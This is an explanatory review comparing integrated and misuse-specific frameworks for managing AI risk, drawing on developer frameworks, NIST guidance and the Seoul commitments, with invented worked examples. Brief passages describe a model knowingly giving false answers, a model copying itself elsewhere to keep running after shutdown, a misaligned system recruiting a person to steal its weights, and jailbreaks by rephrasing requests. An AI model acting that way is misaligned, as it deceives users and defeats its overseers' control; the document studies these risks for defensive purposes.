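# Integrated and Misuse-Specific Frameworks for Managing AI Risk

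## What integrated and misuse-specific frameworks are

A company that builds AI models can manage the harm they could do through an integrated framework or a misuse-specific one. An integrated framework uses one process for every kind of harm, whether the cause is a criminal using a chatbot or a fault in the software that runs a power grid. A misuse-specific framework sets up a separate process for misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Governments face the same choice when they write guidance or law for AI developers.

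An integrated framework is a single risk process that covers misuse and other kinds of risk, with the same steps and owners for all of them. A misuse-specific framework has a scope, methods and measures that concern only deliberate misuse. A layered framework is a compromise in which all kinds of risk share a process, but each has its own threat models (accounts of who could cause harm and how), tests and safeguards. A safeguard here is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as a filter on what a model will answer or a limit on who may use it.

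### Misuse, accidents, misalignment and loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts the ways AI could do severe harm by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. The paper's example is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, nobody means any harm. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that hold up when people check them, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

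Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto other computers and keep running there after its developer tried to switch it off. Loss of control is an outcome, whereas the other terms describe routes to harm. Most of the literature focuses on misalignment as the route to loss of control, but a person could also set a system loose on purpose, which would be misuse.

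The categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They advise applying the protections for both kinds of risk in such mixed cases. This example illustrates much of the argument for and against integration. The ability to break into computers is dangerous whether a criminal or a misaligned system uses it, so one test of that ability tells a developer something about both risks. But the same protection may not work against both, since training a model to refuse criminals' requests does little to stop a model that acts without any request.

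### The four activities of a risk process

Different authors divide risk management into different steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards and lists five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, has four, with governance at the centre. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST also has four, under other names. The labels vary more than the work itself, which can be grouped into identification, measurement, mitigation and transparency for comparing frameworks.

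Identification means finding out what could go wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a developer start with the risks in the existing literature and leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer then breaks each risk into a chain of steps. For a cyberattack, one step might be a language model helping a criminal group discover a vulnerability.

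To measure risk, Campos and colleagues begin with a risk tolerance, a level that the developer undertakes not to exceed. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the developer uses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding threshold. To connect scores with real harm, Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. One question might be which task a model would have to complete before a cybercrime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. The answers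 are informed guesses, which limits how reliably test scores can show whether the risk is within the tolerance, however precisely the tolerance is stated.

Mitigation is anything that reduces the risk. For misuse, Shah and colleagues list training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for attempts to bypass the refusals, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, and protecting the weights from theft. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Transparency means telling outsiders about all this by publishing test results, incident reports and the framework itself.

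Red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards, is used in both identification and measurement. Open-ended red-teaming finds risks that no one had listed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts very long inputs, which can become useful to a would-be bioweapon maker through documents the user feeds it, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Narrower red-teaming measures safeguards. Shah and colleagues test for dangerous capabilities to learn whether a model needs safeguards, and use red-teaming to learn whether those safeguards suffice. They would give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. Even so, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,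 the results depend heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it gets and which tools the model can use.

Companies repeat these steps over a model's life. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a policy paper for the companies with the most capable models, describes assessment that begins before training, with tests on earlier or similar models. Assessment continues at checkpoints during training, is most extensive before release, and recurs at regular intervals afterwards, especially when a major update has made the old results obsolete.

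### One scope, one method, one owner

People use "integrated" for at least three different things, and a framework can have one of them without the others.

One scope means that a single framework covers many kinds of risk. A recent and very broad example is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. Misuse and crime form one of its five risk areas, alongside information integrity, critical systems, effects on society and catastrophic risks. Scope matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the planning stage determines which impacts get attention, whom the developer consults, which tools it uses and how much risk it will accept.

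One method is for the developer to assess and treat all those risks in the same way. The World Internet Conference partly does this, because its responses depend on urgency and consequence, not intent. It calls for quick containment of harm that is frequent and spreads fast, and for tests and thresholds before release when harm may be irreversible. The same rule could thus cover a wave of AI-written scams and a wave of dangerous software faults. Shah and colleagues instead treat misuse and misalignment differently within a single document. For misuse, they block access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, they try to train a well-behaved model, then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed. Some tools, especially monitoring, are used for both.

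Having one owner means that the same people decide. Campos and colleagues want a named owner for each risk, with board oversight and an independent audit function above all the owners, so even their thoroughly unified process splits responsibility at the lower level. A reorganisation can also change who decides without changing the scope or the method. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

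OpenAI is hard to give a single label because it reports misalignment separately but manages it together with misuse. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour, covers only misalignment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, follows a model from research through internal use to public release, and treats misuse and misalignment together at the release stage.

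### Severe risk is not the same as misuse

Most of the documents in this field are frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for severe risks from their most capable models. These policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them. The Oxford memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) gives a similar definition. A framework may cover misuse, loss of control or both, but only where the risks are severe.

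These frameworks emphasize some kinds of misuse more than others, and several also cover models that automate AI research, a danger that requires no malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though the harm from such images is well documented. A framework that names "misuse" as a category can still leave out some kinds of it. The Korean company Naver sorts AI risks into "loss of control" and "misuse", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Naver's framework only 25% for its coverage of known risks, because it includes biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear or radiological ones, and leaves out manipulation.

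### From the 2023 UK paper to the Seoul commitments

The UK government published its paper on emerging processes on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper set out nine processes, the eighth of which is "Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse". Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine that July. The government proposed adding misuse prevention, along with controls on training data.

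Under the misuse heading, a developer should look for patterns of misuse, filter what goes into and comes out of a model, train the model away from harmful answers, restrict accounts that behave suspiciously, prepare to withdraw a model quickly, and keep checking whether the safeguards work and what burdens they place on ordinary users. Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once it has released the weights for anyone to download, it can no longer use many of them. Managing misuse also depends on practices listed under other headings. Tests for hacking ability and for help with biological weapons come under evaluation, and removing dangerous material from training data has its own heading.

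The UK government offered the paper as a reference and did not require anyone to follow it. At the government's request, seven companies described their own policies in the nine areas.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made firmer, though still voluntary, commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the following summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to assess risks from both "foreseeable use and misuse" and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It has no separate heading for misuse. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep it below the thresholds. They also agreed to assign roles and resources for the work and to report publicly on it, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive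 details. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

A few companies had published frameworks earlier, including Anthropic in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025 four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework. According to an earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

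The table classifies six documents by scope and method. Its entry for Meta is based on METR's comparison. Of the six, Meta's framework is the closest to being misuse-specific, although Meta chose its short list of risks by looking for catastrophic outcomes. NIST AI 800-1 also provides government guidance devoted to misuse.

| Document | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control and harms to society | Nine processes, one of them for misuse |
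| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, whatever the cause | One sequence of thresholds, mitigations and halts |
| Campos and colleagues, 2025 | All known risks that plausibly apply, plus new ones from red-teaming | One method, with paired indicators for risk and control |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Severe harm from misuse and misalignment | Separate strategies with some shared tools |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Threat scenarios, judged by how much a model helps the attacker |
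| OpenAI's reporting framework, 2026 | Misalignment only | Tracking, investigation and disclosure of cases |

### What "better" could mean

One approach might be better than the other because companies using it overlook fewer kinds of misuse. It might produce stronger safeguards, so that an attacker needs more time, skill or money to get harmful help. It might lead companies to follow their written policies more often. Or it might result in fewer victims and smaller losses.

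A company can do well on some of the four measures (coverage, safeguard strength, follow-through and harm) and badly on others. It may have excellent defenses against biological weapons and no plan for intimate imagery. Strong safeguards on one model may lead attackers to use a competitor's model, leaving total harm unchanged. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate users. A filter that blocked every question about chemistry would hinder some poisoners, but also a great many students. Harm matters most, but it is the hardest of the four to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made with AI as well documented, but systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain limited. Coverage, safeguard strength and follow-through are easier to study, but they are only proxies for harm.

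No published study appears to have compared integrated and misuse-specific frameworks by how much misuse they prevent. METR compares the contents of companies' policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades them, but both assess the documents, not their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence that AI risk management of any kind works in practice. There are few outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks, and no standardised external audit exists.

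A fair comparison would be difficult even with better data. Companies choose their own frameworks and also differ in their models and customers, so a difference in harm could have several causes. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May, and has since reached version 3.4. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyber risk. A company's harm figures for a single year could therefore cover periods under several versions of its framework.

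## The case for one risk process covering every kind of harm

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US nonprofit that works on digital civil rights and liberties, set out much of the case for integration in a comment to NIST that February. NIST had asked how organisations should change their practices to manage the risks of generative AI. The Center answered that they should manage those risks as part of their general AI governance, without a separate framework. It feared that too narrow a focus would encourage "piecemeal and fractured organizational approaches" that would lead companies to overlook important risks.

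The comment is about a type of technology, so it applies to misuse only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. A company that sets up a new process for whatever currently worries the public may neglect the groundwork that all its processes need. The Center had gathered from AI practitioners that attention to generative AI might have this effect. It also cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations felt they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risk robustly. The survey suggests that the groundwork was weak in 2023, but not that separate frameworks were the cause.

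The groundwork the Center described included records of every AI system a company uses and a list of possible harms, each matched with a "menu" of mitigations. If staff can handle familiar problems from the menu, they have more time for whatever is new about a particular system. The Center accepted that generative AI might need its own tests and safeguards, but wanted companies to add them to this common base.

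### NIST's general framework and its Generative AI Profile

A year earlier, NIST had published a common base of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector, and it divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's rules and responsibilities and applies throughout. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them.

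A bank could follow the same steps to manage both mistakes by its customer-service chatbot and crimes committed through it. It might map the risk that the chatbot gives wrong advice about loans and the risk that fraudsters trick it into revealing account details. It would then measure how often each happens in tests, and manage both by correcting the chatbot or limiting the data it can access.

NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through profiles, and it released one for generative AI on 26 July 2024, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Generative AI Profile has twelve categories of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. One category is information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next is confabulation, in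 which a model states invented facts as if they were true. These have little in common except that generative AI may have made both worse, which was NIST's test for including them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), commenting on the draft, quoted NIST's description of the categories as risks "novel to or exacerbated by" the technology. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Profile treats human behaviour, including misuse and abuse, as a critical source of risk.

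NIST appeared to have published no revision of either document by early December 2026, although it says it is revising the general framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

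The order about misinformation points to a weakness of relying on one general framework. When many organisations take their list of harms from the same source, a political decision about that list affects them all. Deliberately spreading false information is a form of misuse, and a company that worked only from the revised text might not think to look for it.

### From a risk tolerance to a target for safeguards

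NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is too much. Campos and colleagues propose a more exact integrated process that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. They want outside testers to join the open-ended red-teaming, and the developer to promise not to suppress the testers' findings. Staff would then sort the findings in stages and examine the serious ones more thoroughly.

Nuclear engineers use event trees and fault trees to work out how harm could come about. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the failures that could have caused it. Campos and colleagues recommend similar scenarios for AI, with experts estimating the probability of each step.

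The next step is to set a risk tolerance. In aviation the regulator does this, and the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had set an explicit tolerance. They would prefer regulators to set it, as in aviation, but want companies to do so in the meantime. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and unless it states that level, outsiders can only guess it from the safeguards.

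Once a company has set its risk tolerance and the threshold for its risk indicator, they determine the minimum for its control indicator. If the company cannot reach that minimum, it must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a company often has to adjust its models' abilities instead.

Campos and colleagues group the control indicators by what the safeguard does. Some concern containment, such as how hard it would be to steal the model. Others concern deployment, such as how easily users can jailbreak the model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. The most demanding concern assurance, which means positive evidence that a model able to cause serious harm will not do so. At the time of their paper, no one had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

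Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Campos and colleagues recommend doing it then because new security takes a long time to build and a company close to a release date will feel pressure to compromise.

### A worked example

The developer and numbers in this example are invented. A developer will tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to shut down a hospital network. Its risk indicator is the share of 50 hacking tasks that the model can complete, and its threshold is 60%. A new model completes 34, or 68%, which is over the threshold. Experts surveyed by the developer estimate that a model this capable would carry an 8% yearly risk without safeguards.

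To cut the risk from 8% to 1%, the safeguards have to remove 87.5% of it. The company rounds this up to 90% to leave a margin, and sets a control target of stopping 90% of the attacks a red team attempts with the model's help. In the first test, the safeguards stop only 80%. The company then limits the model's hacking help to customers whose identity it has checked, and tests again.

| Invented figures | First test | Second test |
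|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without safeguards | 8% | 8% |
| Attacks stopped (target: 90%) | 80% | 92% |
| Residual yearly risk | 1.6% | 0.64% |
| Tolerance | 1% | 1% |
| Decision | Hold the model back | Release |

The residual risk is the original risk multiplied by the share of attacks that get through. In the second test, that is 8% × 0.08, or 0.64%, which is within the tolerance.

The company's decision depends on the accuracy of the experts' 8% estimate. If the true figure were 20%, the residual risk would be 1.6% and the company should not have released the model, even though every test result would have been the same. The multiplication also assumes that a criminal who is blocked once gives up. Someone who tried ten times, with an independent 8% chance on each attempt, would have a 57% chance of getting through at least once.

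The process continues after release. Campos and colleagues recommend tracking both indicators, along with signs from outside the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals. If real attacks are more common than the experts expected, the company can correct its estimate and tighten the safeguards.

### What a company gains by combining risks

Many harms share causes and remedies. Hacking tests bear on both misuse and misalignment, and some safeguards also serve more than one purpose. Campos and colleagues' containment measures include protecting a model from theft and confining an AI agent that might act on its own, and output filters can catch accidentally harmful answers as well as harmful answers that a user sought. With separate teams, a company might pay for such measures twice, or each team might assume that the other had handled them. The case for a single process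 is strongest for security and monitoring, and weaker for refusal training.

A shared process may also catch harms that no one had thought to list. A tester trying to obtain malware might discover that the model sometimes deletes users' files. A team responsible only for misuse could easily set that finding aside, but a company with one register for all its risks has an obvious place to record it. Systematic lists also help, because people are poor at thinking of harms unaided. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research in which even graduate computer science students with a background in machine learning struggled to identify the harms of particular AI systems. But the Center gives no evidence on how often separate processes miss harms. The scores that graders have given companies' frameworks for coverage are a more direct test.

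Combining risks makes the trade-offs between them easier to see. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among different abilities. Suppose the invented company's 1% had to cover every harm as serious as a hospital shutdown. The hacking risk would use 0.64 percentage points, leaving 0.36 for everything else, including faults in hospital software that the model had helped to write. A manager who wanted a more capable coding model would have to fit any added risk within the same 1%. Two separate teams, each with its own 1%, could double the total risk without either exceeding its limit.

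NIST has been making a similar argument about technology risk in general. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft the agency opened for comment in October, describes how separate teams' risk registers can feed into a single profile of an organisation's risks. According to the bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), this lets executives divide resources among competing risks. The draft's common scale is financial, mission and reputational impact on the organisation itself, but the victims of AI misuse are mostly other people. A scam that ruined a thousand pensioners might barely register on that scale if nobody traced it to the company's model.

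Risks are also harder to compare than the idea of a budget suggests. Ziosi and colleagues list economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, the erosion of trust and violations of rights as harms that may have no common unit. In some industries, a company may accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. It is unclear whether an AI developer could reasonably offset a greater danger of biological attack with fewer discriminatory answers, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Even the Center for Democracy & Technology, which favours a common process, warns that ranking harms mainly by the number of people affected would lead companies to neglect harms to marginalised communities.

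Integration also makes it clearer who is responsible, though responsibility is divided. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, each risk's owner decides what to do about it. A chief risk officer answers for the whole process and challenges those decisions but makes none of them. The roles are separate because people under pressure to meet a deadline are poor judges of their own choices. A shared register lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the plan for reducing it.

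The advantage should be greatest for risks that fall between categories. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person. The person responsible for misuse and the person responsible for misalignment might each leave this case to the other, but the chief risk officer could notice the gap. Companies in many industries already have a central team for this, usually called enterprise risk management. Such a team has less influence when responsibility is spread over several companies. A hospital may buy one firm's product that runs on another firm's model, and Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to decide who should manage which risks.

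### Standards written for narrower systems

Critics of integration can reply that the general standards are too abstract to help much and were mostly written with other technology in mind. ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization published in its current form in 2018, describes a process for managing any risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing AI standards like this one mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task.

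The Center for Democracy & Technology illustrates the difference with a program that scans résumés. The program may well discriminate against some applicants, but it is unlikely to encourage anyone to harm themselves. A general-purpose model could do either, depending on how people use it. Standard risk management begins by defining a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has almost unlimited intended uses. Misuse is even harder to define in advance, because the people responsible look for uses the developer did not intend.

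Another drawback of ISO 31000 for this purpose is that it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which represents an older tradition of product safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, but rely on Guide 51 for much of the content because they are concerned with people's safety.

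They then identify the steps that still lack a sound method. They report that, at the planning stage, most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Past incidents are a limited guide to attacks that have never happened. Many incident databases also depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the cases that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe.

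Deciding what level of risk is acceptable is no easier. Most frontier developers use capability thresholds, which show that harm is possible but not how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how many criminals are active and what other tools they have. Some developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, each new release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

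The measurements are unreliable. Developers do not know how well a score on hacking tasks predicts what happens on a real network, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score. Safeguards have a short track record and have performed poorly against determined attackers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the hospital example, these problems would affect both the experts' 8% and the red team's 92%.

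### How integrators can answer

Most of these difficulties would remain if a company dealt with misuse alone. It would still have to guess how test scores relate to attacks and decide how much risk to accept. Integration contributes most to the problem of adding unlike harms together, but a misuse framework must also weigh unlike harms, such as bioweapons and scams. Ziosi and colleagues class the failure to list likely misuses as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that more work by companies would help more than a different kind of framework.

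Campos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands in enough detail how AI harms would come about, and that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given control target keeps risk within the tolerance. They still want companies to state a tolerance, because otherwise companies would be using an unstated one. This seems right, since outsiders can challenge a published figure such as 1%. But executives may treat a residual risk of 0.64% as a measurement, when it is calculated by multiplying a guess by a test result.

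Profiles answer the criticism that a general framework is too abstract. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes them as versions of its general functions for a specific setting, suited to the user's needs, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST or a company could write one for misuse, but it would need its own threat scenarios, tests and safeguard targets. The general framework would then contribute mainly the risk register, the risk tolerance and the chain of responsibility. Those are worth having if a company uses them to weigh its risks against one another. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly assess each risk separately, and often do not explain how the assessments combine into a decision about the model.

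## The case for a framework designed for misuse

Much of what a misuse profile would need already exists in a separate document from the same agency, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote these voluntary guidelines to address the deliberate use of large general-purpose models to harm public safety, and they exclude accidents. They cover possible future harms, such as a model helping someone develop a biological weapon, and present ones, such as sexual images of children.

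The guidelines are still a draft. The institute published a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second comment period ended on 15 March 2025. By early December 2026, NIST appeared to have neither finished nor withdrawn the guidelines. The institute has meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (SI). On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a different draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. The 2025 draft therefore shows what a misuse framework can contain, but not whether companies would follow it or whether it would work.

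### Seven objectives, from threat profiles to disclosure

The draft has seven objectives: identify the risk, make a plan, protect the model, measure the risk, mitigate it, monitor for misuse and disclose the work. The sequence is much like that of other risk processes, except that at each step the developer has to think about a particular opponent.

Identification starts before training. The developer studies similar models already in use to predict what its planned model will be able to do, and then writes threat profiles. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks they would have to complete, how far the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow. In phishing, for example, criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The criminals might be a small gang whose members write poor English. They have to research their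 targets, write convincing emails, get the emails past spam filters and turn the stolen passwords into cash. A model could help a great deal with the research and writing, but much less with turning the passwords into cash. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use the same skill at finding software flaws in different ways.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm is under each profile and how bad it would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants this estimate to measure marginal risk, so the gang's baseline would be the translation software and older chatbots it already has. The developer should also consider how many such gangs exist, what motivates them and what stands in their way. Where possible, it should check its past predictions against what similar models did after release.

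The developer next makes a plan that matches each worrying ability with safeguards and allows enough time and money to build them. The plan should include the steps the developer will take if tests later show that the safeguards are inadequate. The objective on protecting the model deals with theft, including by employees. Developers who rely on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse should build it only once they have reduced the risk of theft far enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

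Measurement begins with quick automated tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower and more exact tests. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, for example by improving the prompts or giving it software tools, and should allow for any gap between their effort and an attacker's.

A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the threat profile. Two testers working for a week may be a fair match for a petty fraudster, but not for an intelligence service. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. Sometimes the team has to attempt a substitute task because causing the real harm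 would be too dangerous or unethical. The substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, because failure at a harder one would be weak evidence that an attacker would fail too.

Under the mitigation objective, the developer should use safeguards in proportion to the risk and have evidence that they work before relying on them. The residual risk depends partly on the form of release, since far more people can misuse a free download than a service for vetted customers. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be wider when the possible harm is more severe or the risk estimate is less certain. If the risk is still too high, the developer should consider delaying or limiting the release.

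Once the model is available, the developer scans for misuse automatically and has people check what the scans flag. The institute also recommends rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The last objective, disclosure, includes regular public reports on tests, safeguards and decisions. Developers should also share verified cases of misuse with each other and with incident databases, but they may hold back details that would help an attacker. Reports of accidents require this caution less often. A bank can safely publish its chatbot's mistakes about loans, but publishing a working method for defeating the chatbot's safeguards would help fraudsters.

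### Weapons and cyberattacks need different tests

Two appendices apply these objectives to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix distinguishes states from other actors, such as an organised violent group, a trained scientist working alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It divides the obstacles they face into technical ones, such as laboratory skill, operational ones, such as equipment, and motivational ones, such as the belief that the project is too difficult. A model that explains a procedure may reduce the technical obstacles but not the operational ones, so a model's high score on biology questions is weak evidence that an attack has become likely.

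Developers cannot responsibly make a dangerous virus to test whether a model helps people make one, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests using a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. The institute considers uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model, generally more reliable than experts' opinions of the model's answers. Participants should have about as much expertise as the people in the threat profile. Analysts should pay particular attention to the best performers, because a few exceptional results may signal a serious risk even when the average improvement is small.

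Developers can often test hacking skills directly, in isolated copies of real computer systems. Telling attackers from defenders is harder. A criminal may ask a model to find the flaws in a program while posing as the programmer who wants to fix them, and refusing such requests would turn away real programmers too. The institute therefore suggests watching accounts over longer periods for signs of attack. A developer could also give verified defenders early access so that they can repair flaws before criminals find them. This head start has limits because many organisations install repairs slowly and some old systems can no longer receive them.

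These differences support specialising by type of threat more than using a single method for all misuse. The specialised guidance also has gaps. The institute lists sexual images of children, and of real people who have not consented, among the harms its guidelines address, but neither appendix covers them.

### Calculating the marginal risk of phishing

The cyber appendix describes three ways a model could increase attacks. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attacked before. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time, so each attack takes 80% as long and the attacker can make 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing harm.

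The same reasoning works for large-scale phishing. The expected harm per year is:

number of actors × chance that each attempts a campaign × chance of success × harm per success

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Invented figures | Existing tools only | New model, no safeguards | New model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to run a campaign | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
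| Chance that each attempts one in a year | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Loss per successful campaign | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $28.8 million | $14.4 million |
| Marginal risk | – | $18.8 million | $4.4 million |

Without safeguards, no single factor rises by more than 60%, but the increases together nearly triple the loss (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.88). The developer can also use the calculation to choose safeguards, because each safeguard acts on a different factor. Identity checks might keep newcomers out, the threat of losing an account might discourage attempts, and filters might make the emails less convincing. Together, they remove about three quarters of the marginal risk in the example.

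The institute acknowledges that, in practice, the factors affect one another. Harm may rise more slowly than the number of attacks if the extra targets are harder to deceive, or faster if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare disasters, the institute suggests having experts estimate the harm and the increase in its likelihood, then multiplying the two.

The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a competitor had already released a similar model, and yearly losses had risen to $26 million. Measured from that baseline, the new model would add only $2.8 million, even with no safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues raised this problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reported in June 2025 that Anthropic measured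 risk before safeguards from a fixed 2023 baseline, whereas Meta asked what its model made possible beyond existing tools, including other companies' models. A fixed baseline prevents risk creep, but can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors are careless.

### Why misuse might need its own process

Average test results are misleading when an adversary can adapt. If a chatbot gives wrong advice in one of every 1,000 test conversations, the company can roughly estimate how often it will mislead customers. A filter that misses one of every 1,000 harmful requests in testing could fail much more often in use, because an attacker will search for the wording that gets through, use it every time and perhaps share it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases the request or adds text to it. The Frontier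 Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where risk management focuses more on unintentional failures.

This is a good reason to run adversarial tests, but a company can run them within an integrated framework. Campos and colleagues include red-teaming in theirs. A separate process would help most where a general one tends to replace the attacker's best result with an average.

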